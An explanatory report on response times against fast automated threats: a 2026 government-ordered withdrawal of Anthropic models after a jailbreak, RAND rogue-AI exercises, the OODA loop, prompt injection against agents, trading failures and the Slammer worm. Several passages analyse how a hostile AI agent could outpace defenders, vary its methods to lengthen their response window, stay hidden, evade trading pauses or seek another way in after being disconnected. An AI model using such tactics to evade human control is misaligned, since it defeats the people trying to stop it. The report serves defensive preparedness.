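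### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June 2026

Governments can move much faster than these deadlines suggest. Anthropic had restricted a model called Mythos 5 because of its hacking ability. On 9 June 2026, the company released Claude Fable 5, a version with safeguards meant to keep that ability from ordinary users. Three days later, the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw both models.

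Detection took two days at most. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the government heard about it partly by chance. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak on a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did that day. The government would probably have found out soon anyway, because at least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning (Axios, *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

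Officials considered the jailbreak a threat to national security, but Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes it as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. The company said the technique had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and had read Amazon's report, also thought the government's response was out of proportion.

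The White House took about a day to decide. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act* names seven officials who took part in the discussions, including Bessent and the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. At 1 p.m. on Friday, according to a source at Anthropic, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down. The company did not, and at 5:21 p.m. it received an order barring all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from using them. Anthropic had no way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone by about 10 p.m.

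The shutdown came a little over 24 hours after Amazon's warning, long enough for about 500 three-minute attempts. That is quick for a government, and several circumstances helped. Bessent was already leading the administration's response to Mythos, and the National Security Agency had been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. The Commerce Department used an export power it believed it already had, so nobody waited for Congress. One company controlled the models and obeyed the order, and no AI system was trying to prevent the shutdown.

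The government may also have saved time by acting without a firm legal basis. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground". Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises an article in which the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein argues that the United States has enormous power over advanced AI but no coherent rules for when to use it. The government allowed a limited release of Mythos 5 on 26 June, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). It lifted the restrictions on both models on 30 June after reviewing the national security concerns, according to Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026).

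If Anthropic was right about the jailbreak, the government took a widely used product away for 18 days because of a false alarm. Mistakes like that could make officials more hesitant next time. One way to avoid choosing between speed and accuracy is to do more of the interpretation before a model is released and the response window opens. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reports that ten days before the withdrawal, President Trump signed an order setting up voluntary government vetting of advanced models for up to a month before release.

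### Responding to an AI out of control

Stopping an AI system that had spread beyond its developer's computers would be much harder, because no company could switch it off. RAND, an American policy research organisation, published several studies of this problem in 2025. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise run four times with different groups. The participants played senior members of the US National Security Council during a massive cyberattack of unknown origin. About a week later in the game, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had caused it and were spreading through computer systems around the world.

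The designers chose that week, so it isn't evidence of how long a real investigation would take. The participants' difficulties in the meantime are better evidence. They knew about the attack from the start, so a faster alarm would not have helped them. But they wanted very different responses depending on whether China, terrorists or a rogue AI was behind it, and some of those responses were incompatible. They wanted a way to analyse AI systems quickly, and many pointed out that the people who could do this mostly work for private companies. The government would also have to ask the owners of the affected networks what the AI was doing.

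Participants also wanted a plan for finding, tracking and shutting down compromised systems, and said that the United States had neither such a plan nor the means to carry one out. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) also treats loss of control as an emergency to prepare for. In the example of the copied files, preparation meant letting an engineer disconnect one server. A government would have to decide in advance who may disconnect a power company or a phone network, and on what evidence.

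Urgency can speed up a decision even without a plan. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes another RAND exercise, in which participants advised on how to respond to the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. Their advice depended on how much time they thought they had. Those who believed the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured aggressive action, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures.

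RAND's *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three last-resort options for a government: disabling electronics with a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere, shutting down the internet worldwide, and deploying specialised AI against the rogue one. In principle, a single country could carry out any of them at short notice without other countries' agreement. But the first two would do enormous damage to the people they were meant to protect, so a president would want to be very sure what was happening before ordering either. Identifying the cause could therefore take up most of the response time, however quickly the military could act on the order.

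## What the OODA loop says about out-pacing an opponent

People respond more slowly when an opponent keeps them confused about what is happening. John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel and fighter pilot, built a theory of conflict around this effect. He valued speed, but he thought the most important part of a decision was making sense of the situation. Many people nonetheless take his theory to mean that the side with the faster decision cycle wins.

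### From air combat to the OODA loop

Boyd published almost nothing. He explained his ideas in long briefings that he kept revising, and the slides appear in *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* (Boyd, 2018). One source of the theory was a 1974 contest between two prototype fighters, the YF-16 and the YF-17. Frans Osinga, a former F-16 pilot, writes in his introduction to *Snowmobiles and Grand Ideals* (Brown and Osinga, 2025) that Boyd's method of comparing aircraft had predicted a close result, but the YF-16 won easily because it could switch manoeuvres more quickly. A set of slides from Slightly East of New (2010), a website about Boyd's work, groups this contest with the German invasion of France in 1940 and Israel's 1976 raid to free hostages at Entebbe airport in Uganda. Boyd thought that in each case one side changed what it was doing faster than the other could follow.

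Boyd's four stages are observing, orienting (interpreting the observations), deciding and acting. Acting changes the situation, so the cycle starts again. Most diagrams show a plain circle, which Boyd never drew. In his sketch, from a 1995 briefing called *The Essence of Winning and Losing*, he labelled the decision a hypothesis and the action a test, with feedback from both returning to observation. He also drew lines from orientation straight to observation and action. For example, an experienced pilot knows where to look for threats and turns away from a missile without stopping to choose.

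Orientation draws on culture, past experience, new information and genetic inheritance, so two people can see the same thing and understand it differently. An engineer who has watched hundreds of nightly backups may assume a large file transfer is another backup, while a colleague who has dealt with data theft checks where the files are going.

### Getting inside an opponent's loop

Boyd advised commanders to get "inside" an opponent's loop, which means changing the situation before the opponent has finished responding to the last change. Suppose a security team takes 30 minutes to get from noticing something to acting on it, and an AI agent changes its method of attack every 10 minutes:

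1. At 9:00 the agent starts trying stolen passwords, and the team notices the failed logins.
2. At 9:10 the agent gives up on passwords and looks for a flaw in the company's website.
3. At 9:20 it tries to get in through a supplier's account.
4. At 9:30 the team resets every employee's password.

The reset would have been a good response at 9:00. By 9:30 it blocks a method the agent stopped using at 9:10. It also locks out employees, whose failed logins look like more of the attack, so the team starts its next cycle with worse information than it had for the first.

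Osinga explains that the effects of a late or mistaken response grow as its results feed back into later decisions. An attacker therefore needs only an early advantage and a way to stop the opponent from making up for it. An editor's note in Slightly East of New's *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop* calls this as good a definition as any of operating inside the loop.

Dividing the response window by the time per attempt treats the window as fixed, but under Boyd's theory an attacker who keeps changing methods can lengthen it. *Colonel John Boyd's Thoughts on Disruption* (Price, 2023) summarises the usual view that turning inside an opponent's cycle forces the opponent to observe, orient and decide again. If a team needs two hours to understand an attack, and each new method adds 30 minutes, four changes of method extend the window to four hours. The attacker then has time for 80 three-minute attempts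 instead of 40.

Some responses work even when the team's information is out of date. Disconnecting the company's servers at 9:30 would have stopped the agent, whichever method it was using by then. Getting inside the defenders' loop helps an attacker most when they have to match their response to the attack, and least when they can tolerate shutting everything down.

### Whether the faster loop wins

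The popular reading of Boyd has had official backing. Osinga notes that in the mid-1990s the US Joint Chiefs of Staff promised American forces "OODA-loop dominance", meaning they would go through the four stages much more quickly than their opponents. Boyd did recommend operating at a faster tempo than the enemy, but he also wanted actions to be less conspicuous and more irregular. An opponent can prepare for a fast but steady rhythm. The Strategy Bridge's *The OODA Loop and the Half-Beat* uses boxing to illustrate the value of timing, since a fighter is most vulnerable in the instant between landing a jab and throwing the next punch.

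Paul Tremblay, a US Marine Corps major, complains in *Shaping and Adapting* (Tremblay, 2015) that people have come to emphasise absolute speed over relative speed and effectiveness. An agent that already changes its method three times for each response its opponent makes is inside the opponent's OODA loop. Doubling the agent's speed gives it more attempts but may not confuse the opponent much further.

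Boyd's notes on the car industry show how little speed helps a side that misunderstands its rival. He wrote them in the margins of his books, and *The OODA Loop and Lean* (Richards and Rivera) reproduces them. He thought Japanese carmakers were "totally inside" Detroit's loop because they understood their own way of thinking and the Americans', while the Americans understood only their own. From 1984, General Motors could watch Toyota's methods in a factory the two companies ran together, but it took 15 years to take the lessons seriously. Observing more often would hardly have helped its managers, who already had plenty to observe. Slightly East of New's *Speed versus Quickness* (2025) calls this sort of failure, in which people's orientation distorts what they observe, "incestuous amplification".

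Speed can still decide a contest when both sides understand the situation about equally well. In 1981 Yamaha announced that it would overtake Honda as the world's largest motorcycle maker. Richards and Rivera recount that Honda introduced 113 new models over the next 18 months, against Yamaha's 37, and Yamaha gave up. Both companies knew the motorcycle business well, so a difference in understanding seems an unlikely explanation. (Honda was also the bigger company, which must have helped.)

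In practice, speed and orientation are hard to separate. Raska (2025), in *Mitigating the Risks of AI-Driven OODA Loops in Military Decision-Making*, writes that Boyd believed pilots who got through the four stages faster had a decisive edge. Raska also credits the US Navy's Top Gun programme, which began in 1969, with dramatically improving pilots' performance. Realistic training helps pilots recognise what is going on, which lets them skip most of the deliberation.

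None of these cases is strong evidence for a general law. It is easy to say after a contest that the winner was inside the loser's loop, and Boyd and his followers picked examples that suited them. Osinga, who admires Boyd, concedes that he used history selectively. James Hasik objects that Boyd applied theorems from mathematics and physics to human conflict by analogy, without justification. The theory is more useful for explaining how a fast opponent can cause confusion than for predicting who will win.

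### Whether a machine can orient itself

If orientation matters so much, automating the other stages may achieve little, as James Johnson's *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (2022) argues about military command. Johnson accepts that machine learning speeds up standardised work such as sorting intelligence and planning supplies. But it relies on patterns in past data, so its predictions get worse when data are scarce, biased or deliberately falsified, as they often are in war. Human commanders also bring experience, emotion and an understanding of politics to new situations. Johnson concludes that people will matter more as armies automate, because someone has to deal with the situations that the machines handle poorly.

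Johnson wrote before today's agents existed, and his claim that machines cannot do this kind of work now looks too strong. The ransomware agent that diagnosed and repaired its own failed login was orienting in Boyd's sense. That case was easy, though, because the agent could see within seconds whether each login had worked. An agent usually has no such signal about whether a security team has noticed it or what the team intends to do. Johnson's argument is still persuasive for questions like these, where there is little evidence and an opponent may be hiding it.

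It also applies to defenders who use AI to respond faster. Raska warns of a "digital fog of war", in which several AI systems of varying reliability interpret the same events and leave people less sure of what is happening. A company that automates the observe, orient and decide stages might act within a minute and still shut down the wrong server.

### Retries as tests

Boyd's labels for decision and action, hypothesis and test, describe a retry well: the agent has to observe the result and reorient before it tries again. Suppose a login fails for one of 16 equally likely reasons, each with its own fix, and each attempt takes three minutes. The time to success depends heavily on how the agent chooses its next fix:

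| How the agent chooses | Attempts needed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats its first fix | 1 if the first guess is right; otherwise it never succeeds | 3 minutes or never |
| Picks at random and forgets its failures | 16 on average | 48 minutes |
| Tries each fix once | 8.5 on average | About 26 minutes |
| Uses each error message to rule out half of the remaining reasons | 5 at most | 15 minutes at most |

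If studying the error messages adds three minutes to each attempt, the agent in the last row makes 10 attempts an hour instead of 20, but it still succeeds within half an hour. The random agent makes 20 attempts and has a 72% chance of success by the end of the hour.

Speed can make up for a lack of learning, and so add many effective retries, only when there are few enough possibilities to search blindly. If the random agent needed only 18 seconds per attempt, it would succeed after about five minutes on average, sooner than the careful agent could be sure of succeeding. But with a million possible reasons instead of 16, the random agent would need about 208 days on average, while the careful agent would need at most 21 attempts, or about two hours at six minutes each.

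Repetition also helps the defender. Boyd advised denying opponents any pattern that would let them make sense of one's activity, and a long run of identical failed logins is a very simple pattern. Repeating one method may therefore shorten the response window, which changing methods can lengthen.

### When the observations are false

All of this assumes that the agent can trust what it observes. *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* (Schneier and Raghavan, 2025) argues that AI agents often can't. Physics gave Boyd's pilots some protection, since an enemy had to use stealth or jamming to fool a radar. An agent reads web pages, documents and the output of software tools, any of which an adversary may have written. In prompt injection, the adversary plants text that the agent mistakes for instructions. Language models are vulnerable to this because they process instructions and data as one sequence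 of tokens, with no reliable way to mark which tokens they should obey.

Someone who supplies an agent's observations is inside its loop more literally than Boyd meant. Schneier and Raghavan conclude that the loop's speed is then irrelevant, or even a weakness, because a faster loop leaves less time for checking. They say an agent can be any two of fast, smart and secure, but not all three.

They are worried about criminals hijacking useful agents, but a defender could exploit the same weakness in a harmful one. In the example of the 16 reasons, suppose the server's first error message is false and leads the agent to rule out the eight reasons that include the real one. The agent's next four attempts will all fail, however intelligently it makes them. It can then tell that something was wrong, but not which message was false. A faster agent reaches this point sooner but is no better at identifying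 the false message. Likewise, the agent that broke into Amazon's decoy server worked very quickly, but the server had been set up to be attacked.

Memory makes the problem worse. An agent needs a record of its failures to learn from them, but as Schneier and Raghavan point out, false information stays in that record and affects later decisions. Deleting the record removes the false information, but also everything the agent has learned. Agents that share their results can also spread the errors, so a false message to one agent may lead a thousand copies to give up on the right method.

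Speed leaves an agent less time for checking only if the agent uses it to act sooner. An agent that becomes ten times faster could keep acting at its old pace and spend the extra time on verification. One reader of the essay also objected that people build reliable institutions, such as hospitals, out of unreliable parts. But checking requires a source that the adversary doesn't control. If the defender controls the whole server, the agent's checks could all return false but consistent results, however many it runs.

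### From a duel to an institution

A pilot in a dogfight has one opponent with one decision cycle, whereas a company or an army has many cycles running at once. The military writer J. P. Storr argues that real command processes therefore don't look like OODA loops, and that it is risky to apply lessons from aircraft design to the command of large formations. Osinga replies that critics like Storr mostly attack the simple circular version of the loop, and that Boyd's later briefings treat organisations as many connected parts. Storr's objection still limits what one can infer about AI, because an agent may be faster than some of an institution's decision cycles and slower than others. Suppose a company has a filter that blocks suspicious traffic within a second, an analyst who responds in half an hour and an executive who responds in five hours. An agent whose attempts take three minutes each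 out-paces both people but not the filter.

A pilot may die from one bad mistake, but an institution can survive one team's confusion if another team understands what is happening. For example, US officials would probably have heard about the jailbreak in Anthropic's model even if Amazon had stayed silent, because other companies called them too. Johnson borrows the sociologist Charles Perrow's distinction between tightly coupled systems, in which trouble spreads quickly, and loosely coupled ones such as universities, which have more time to recover. In a loosely coupled system, however, the team that understands the problem may not have the power to stop it, or a warning may reach people who misread it, as happened at OpenAI in June 2026.

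The attacker's aims can differ too. Boyd wanted to produce fear, mistrust and panic until the enemy's organisation collapsed. An AI system that needs more attempts is usually better off if the defenders are calm and mistaken about what is happening, because frightened executives may disconnect everything. Rapid, varied attacks tend to alarm people, so an agent may have to choose between confusing its opponents and staying hidden from them.

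Boyd recommended that one's own side build a shared orientation. People with different skills should face a wide variety of situations together until they interpret events in similar ways. They then need fewer explicit messages, and junior members can act on their own while still doing what their superiors would want. An engineer who is allowed to disconnect a server without asking has to recognise an attack when she sees one. Practising with the executives beforehand would help her do so and give them a reason to trust her with the decision.

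## Trading failures that outran human supervision

For about two decades, financial firms have let software trade faster than people can follow. Exchanges record every trade to a fraction of a second, so trading failures give unusually exact figures for how long people take to understand and stop a fast machine. In 2010 a collapsing market began to recover just after an automatic five-second pause. In 2012 one firm's staff took 45 minutes to stop their own software, which was losing about $10 million a minute.

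### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

Two American regulators investigated the 2010 crash: the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees shares, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprints a summary of their report. The report centres on the E-Mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Investors were already worried about Greek debt that day, and by 2:30 p.m. the total value of offers to buy E-Minis had fallen by 55% since the morning.

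- **2:32 p.m.** A mutual fund company starts selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aims to make up 9% of the trading volume of the previous minute, whatever the price.
- **2:41.** High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, have built up about 3,300 contracts and start selling them on. The price falls by about 3% in four minutes.
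- **2:45:13.** These firms are now passing contracts back and forth among themselves. In 14 seconds they trade more than 27,000 and end up with only about 200 more than they started with. The price drops another 1.7%.
- **2:45:28.** The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers automatically halt E-Mini trading for five seconds.
- **2:45:33.** Trading resumes, the price steadies and soon begins to rise.
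- **2:51.** The fund company's program stops selling, with prices rising rapidly.

The program treated high volume as a sign that the market could absorb more. When the fast traders passed the same contracts around, volume rose, so the program sold faster. The company had sold a position this large once before, using both human traders and programs that took account of price. Selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours then and 20 minutes on 6 May.

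Duffy (2010), the chairman of the exchange's parent company, told the Senate that the price had dropped 12.75 points, or more than 1%, in the half-second before the pause. Nobody could have chosen to halt trading in that time; the exchange had programmed the conditions for a halt beforehand. The five-second pause was also too short for anyone to find out what was wrong, but it gave buyers a chance to return. The price rose after the pause, even though the fund company sold more than half of its contracts then.

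Pauses had the opposite effect in the market for individual shares. Many trading firms had programmed their systems to stop when prices moved too far, and many of these systems stopped at about 2:45. People then had to decide whether to restart them. They checked whether the prices were real, whether their firms could bear the risk and whether the exchanges might cancel the trades. Some feared a catastrophe that they hadn't heard about yet. Others tried to trade by hand but could follow only a few shares, because volume had risen nearly tenfold.

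While they deliberated, some shares had almost no buyers. Orders to sell at any price were matched with "stub quotes", placeholder offers that dealers never expect anyone to accept, and some shares sold for a penny. Others sold for $100,000. The firms' separate pauses removed buyers while other people kept selling, whereas the exchange's pause had stopped buyers and sellers together.

Most prices were back to normal by 3:00. That evening the exchanges agreed to cancel more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level, so a sale at a 55% loss still stood.

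### Explaining the crash and charging a trader

The steepest part of the crash on 6 May 2010 lasted four and a half minutes. The regulators published preliminary findings on 18 May and their full report on 30 September, 147 days after the crash, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010).

Even then, others disputed it. *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (Golub, Keane and Poon, 2012) reports that Nanex, a company that analyses market data, instead blamed floods of price quotes and delays in the data that traders relied on. Nanex also found that the fund company's program had waited for buyers to come to it, so it hadn't used up the available offers to buy. Another analysis, *The Flash Crash*, concludes that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash and had traded in the same way on the three previous days. If so, watching those firms for odd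 behaviour would not have given any warning.

In April 2015, nearly five years after the crash, British police arrested Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader who worked from his parents' house in west London. American prosecutors accused him of contributing to the crash by "spoofing", which means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. His program placed large offers to sell E-Minis and kept moving them away from the market price so that nobody would accept them. The exchange had questioned his orders in 2010, but he kept spoofing for years. He pleaded guilty in 2016. It remains unclear how much he contributed to the crash, which had several other plausible causes.

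### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in listed shares in the United States. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the firm's failure to code called Power Peg, which it had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted.

Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Power Peg, a function of the router, had originally counted the shares it bought or sold so that it would stop once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counting to another part of the router and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. In July 2012 the firm set out to install new code on the router's eight servers. The new code reused the signal that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked his work.

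When the market opened at 9:30 on 1 August, that server responded to the signal by running Power Peg. It kept sending orders because it did not register when they had been filled. From 212 customer orders, Knight made 4 million trades in 154 different shares, an average of nearly 1,500 a second. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't have. Knight lost more than $460 million getting out of these positions.

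The first warning had come at 8:01, an hour and a half before the market opened, when Knight's computers began sending staff 97 emails that named the router and included the words "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alarms, and staff generally didn't read them.

Once trading began, senior staff also quickly noticed a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but they couldn't tell where it was coming from because the account collected trades from several sources. The monitoring screen did not display the limit and ran late when trading was heavy. Staff spent most of the 45 minutes interpreting what they saw, which is Boyd's orientation stage, and Knight's router stayed connected to the exchanges throughout.

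One attempted repair made things worse. The staff correctly noticed that the trouble began with the new code, but they misjudged which servers had the fault and removed the code from the seven where it was working properly. The signal then switched on Power Peg on those servers too.

Disconnecting the router would have stopped the losses, even before anyone had diagnosed the fault. If the losses built up evenly, disconnecting it after five minutes would have saved about $400 million. Knight had no written procedures for such an emergency, and cutting off the router meant turning away paying customers, so its staff tried to fix the fault while the system was running.

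An automatic limit would have been far quicker. Knight's unwanted positions grew by almost $2.5 million a second on average, so the account would have passed its $2 million limit in about one second. But Knight had not connected the limit to any system that could block orders. It already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups, and an SEC rule required firms to have controls that kept their orders within preset limits.

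The exchanges cancelled trades in only six of the stocks. The Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) reports that the losses nearly bankrupted Knight. The SEC fined Knight more than 14 months after the failure.

### Price spikes too short for people to react

Some price movements end before anyone could respond. Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012), in *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, searched American share prices from 2006 to 2011 for sudden crashes and spikes. They counted cases in which a price moved at least ten times in a row in the same direction and changed by more than 0.8%, all within 1.5 seconds. They found 18,520, or about 12 per trading day. They published a later version as *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (2013).

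Johnson and colleagues found that the sizes of events lasting more than a second followed a power law, the usual pattern for large price changes, in which bigger moves become rarer at a steady rate. The sizes stopped fitting this pattern when they included shorter events, starting at about 650 milliseconds for crashes and 950 for spikes. A chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds just to realise that her king is in checkmate. The researchers concluded that people drop out of the market at these speeds and leave it to machines.

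Their explanation is that fast programs crowd into the same strategies. In their model, traders look at the last *m* price movements, each either up or down, and choose from 2^(*m*+1) strategies. A very fast program has to be simple, so *m* is small. If *m* is 3, there are only 16 strategies, and 1,000 traders will average more than 60 per strategy. Traders who share a strategy all buy or sell at once, and the price jumps. If *m* is 12, there are 8,192 strategies, so few traders share one and their orders mostly cancel out. By the model's formulas, typical price swings are at least 144 units when *m* is 3 and about 30 when *m* is 12.

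Golub and colleagues found a simpler cause for many of these events. They examined 5,140 and traced 68% to intermarket sweep orders, which a trader can send straight to one exchange. American rules protect only the best price on each exchange. Once a trader has sent orders to trade at those prices, a sweep order can run through worse and worse prices on one exchange while better ones remain on others. In one case, 58 trades, 57 of them from sweep orders, pushed Goldman Sachs shares down 1.6% in less than 400 milliseconds.

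Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2018), in *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes*, also doubt that the events require many interacting machines. In about 60% of the cases they studied from 2007 and 2008, a single order moved the quoted price by at least 0.5%, and a person could have placed it. Their data gave times only to the nearest second, a serious limitation for events this short. Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, had much finer data and reached a similar conclusion. They think traders cancel their offers, leaving gaps between the remaining prices, and the next order moves the price across a gap. They counted 526 events among 100 shares in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021, but 444 of those in 2021 were in American Airlines shares on one day, during a buying frenzy.

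The simpler explanations seem more likely for most of these events, because they are based on the orders themselves, while Johnson and colleagues infer crowding from the overall pattern. Whatever starts an event, a person is too slow to interrupt it, so any protection has to be in place beforehand. Most of the events do little damage. According to *The October 2014 United States Treasury bond flash crash*, many market participants stopped tracking them because they were so common.

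### Trading pauses since 2010

The SEC approved trading pauses for individual shares on 10 June 2010, more than three months before it could fully explain the Flash Crash. If the price of a share in the S&P 500 changed by 10% within five minutes, trading in it stopped everywhere for five minutes. Regulators could adopt this rule without knowing who or what had caused the crash, because a pause works the same way for many causes.

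Bad trades can still happen before a pause begins. In April 2011 the exchanges submitted a plan to the SEC for limit up-limit down (LULD), a system that blocks trades outside a moving price band. For most large companies' shares, the band extends 5% above and below the average price of the last five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes. The system began as a trial, and the SEC approved making it permanent in April 2019, according to a filing under the LULD Plan (2023).

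The system faced its hardest test on 24 August 2015, when prices fell sharply at the opening and it paused trading nearly 1,300 times. Many of the pauses affected funds that hold shares in many companies. Traders normally keep such a fund's price close to the value of its shares, but they struggled to do so when they couldn't trade the fund or some of those shares. As in 2010, stopping trading in one part of a connected market caused problems elsewhere.

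A separate rule stops the whole American share market for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day. It took effect four times in March 2020, as the coronavirus spread, and the market ended each of those days well down. That doesn't mean the pauses failed, because investors were selling on bad news that was still true 15 minutes later. In 2010 a short pause brought buyers back after they had disappeared for a few minutes.

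The price bands also leave gaps. The average event in Golub and colleagues' sample moved the price by 2.45%, which would fit inside a 5% band. Henrichs and colleagues found that most events happen just after the market opens at 9:30 or after it closes at 4:00, and the bands do not apply after the close. MEMX's *Evolving Investor Protections for 24-Hour Trading* (2025) asked the members of an American exchange whether to extend the bands to overnight trading. A band also limits only the price, so it would do little to stop a firm like Knight from trading enormous quantities at nearly normal prices.

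### Whether AI will make financial crises faster

The programs in these cases followed fixed rules. Danielsson and Uthemann (2024) argue in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* that AI systems that can adapt will be more dangerous. In a crisis, each bank or fund has to choose whether to stay or to run by selling its assets or withdrawing its money. The first to run gets the best prices, so faster investors have more reason to leave early, and slower ones have more reason to fear being last. Danielsson and Uthemann expect that crises that once took days or weeks could unfold in minutes or hours.

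Their model describes the strength of the financial system by θ, the share of investors who must run to cause a crisis. A crisis happens if θ is below the threshold

θ* = (c ÷ b) × [(1 − μ)p + μ].

Here c is the cost of staying, b is the payoff from staying if no crisis occurs, μ is the share of investors that are AI systems, and p is the probability that a human who tries to run gets out in time. An AI always gets out in time. If c ÷ b is 0.5 and p is 0.6, the threshold is 0.3 when all investors are human and 0.4 when half are AI systems. A financial system that collapses only if at least 35% of investors run is therefore safe in the first case and collapses in the second.

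The equation supports the claim that fast investors make a market more fragile, but it doesn't include time, so the prediction of minutes or hours depends on the more general argument about who sells first. Danielsson and Uthemann also expect AI systems to behave alike, because firms will train them on similar data and build them in similar ways. This resembles the crowding described by Johnson and colleagues, but it could affect much larger sums over longer periods.

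Danielsson and Uthemann doubt that trading pauses will contain AI trading systems. If a 5% fall triggers a pause, an AI might sell just enough to keep the fall under 5%, or move to another market where the rule doesn't apply. Human supervisors can't follow decisions made at this speed, and a firm that removes them gains an advantage over its competitors. Danielsson and Uthemann therefore want central banks to commit in advance to lending automatically once prices fall by a set amount. Investors would then have less reason to rush to sell in the hope of profiting from a bigger fall. But firms that can count on a rescue may take more risks.

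Events in 2025 showed how quickly markets now react, although AI does not appear to have caused them. On 7 April a false report that President Trump was considering a 90-day pause in tariffs added more than $2 trillion to the value of American shares in about ten minutes. The White House denied it, and prices fell back. On 10 October Trump threatened new tariffs on China, and within a day cryptocurrency exchanges automatically closed about $19 billion of bets made with borrowed money. Each forced sale lowered prices, which triggered more sales. Those exchanges have no common rule for pausing trading.

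Fortune (2026) reports that AI agents' share of monthly requests at Alpaca, a broker that lets software place trades, rose from under 10% in late 2025 to 30% in early 2026. Many requests are only for prices, so the agents' share of trading may be much lower.

### Differences from an AI that retries

None of these programs failed at something and tried again. Knight's router kept trading after it had filled its customers' orders because it didn't track how much it had filled. Its 4 million trades were not repeated attempts at a task, and it didn't learn from them. The people trying to repair it came closer to retrying. When the losses continued after one fix, they tried another, but one of their attempts did harm because they had misdiagnosed the problem.

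The 45 minutes are still useful as a measured response time. An AI could make 15 attempts of three minutes each in that time, even at a firm whose senior staff were at work, saw the problem almost at once and were losing large sums while they decided what to do. Better preparation could have cut the time to seconds. But Knight's router did nothing to prevent its own shutdown. An AI system trying to continue could look for another way in after being disconnected, so the same staff would probably have needed longer to stop it.

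Exchanges can also undo some trading mistakes, because they know who traded with whom and at what price and have the authority to cancel trades. In 2010, people were slow to understand what had happened, but this did less harm because prices recovered within half an hour and exchanges cancelled the worst trades that evening. The theft of a file can't be undone this way, because the thief can keep a copy.

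Sarao comes closest in these cases to a persistent adversary, because he had a harmful aim, used a program to pursue it and repeated the method on hundreds of days. His orders looked fairly ordinary because traders routinely cancel most of theirs, and prosecutors had to show that he had never meant to fill his. This protected him from the authorities much more than speed did.

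## Computer intrusions that run in seconds and minutes

The trading programs did nothing to prevent people from switching them off. Computer intruders usually face defenders who want to stop them, but some have still finished before anyone could respond. The clearest example is more than twenty years old and involved no AI.

### The Slammer worm

A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer without human help. Slammer, also known as Sapphire, began spreading shortly before 5:30 a.m. UTC on 25 January 2003. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) estimates its growth from the traffic it sent to monitored networks. In the first minute, the number of infected computers doubled every 8.5 seconds. At that rate, one infected computer would become 65,000 in about two and a quarter minutes. Growth slowed after about three minutes because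 the worm's own traffic was clogging the networks, but it still infected more than 90% of vulnerable computers within ten minutes, and at least 75,000 computers in all.

Slammer was fast because it didn't wait for replies. The worm fitted into one packet, and early on each infected computer sent an average of about 4,000 packets a second to random internet addresses. Code Red, a worm that infected about 360,000 computers in July 2001, had to wait at each address for an answer or a timeout. The number of computers infected by Code Red took about 37 minutes to double.

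A packet was less than a full attempt, because the worm never checked whether it had worked. Only about one address in 57,000 belonged to a vulnerable computer, so almost every packet failed, and later packets were aimed no better than earlier ones. The worm could still spread this way because the internet had only 4.3 billion addresses. At their peak, the copies together sent 55 million packets a second, a rate that Moore and colleagues estimate would cover 90% of the internet in a little over ten minutes.

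Many sites were blocking Slammer's traffic within an hour, which was quick by normal standards. The traffic was easy to recognise and used a network port that few people needed. But even the earliest blocking began long after the worm had infected nearly every vulnerable computer, so it relieved congestion without preventing infections. Most owners could have protected their computers in time only by installing a patch that Microsoft had released about six months earlier.

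Slammer carried no harmful instructions, but the network congestion it caused disrupted cash machines and led airlines to cancel flights. The congestion also made the worm obvious. Moore and colleagues think that if Slammer had stopped spreading after ten minutes, people would have needed hours or days to identify the attack and would never have found many of the infected machines.

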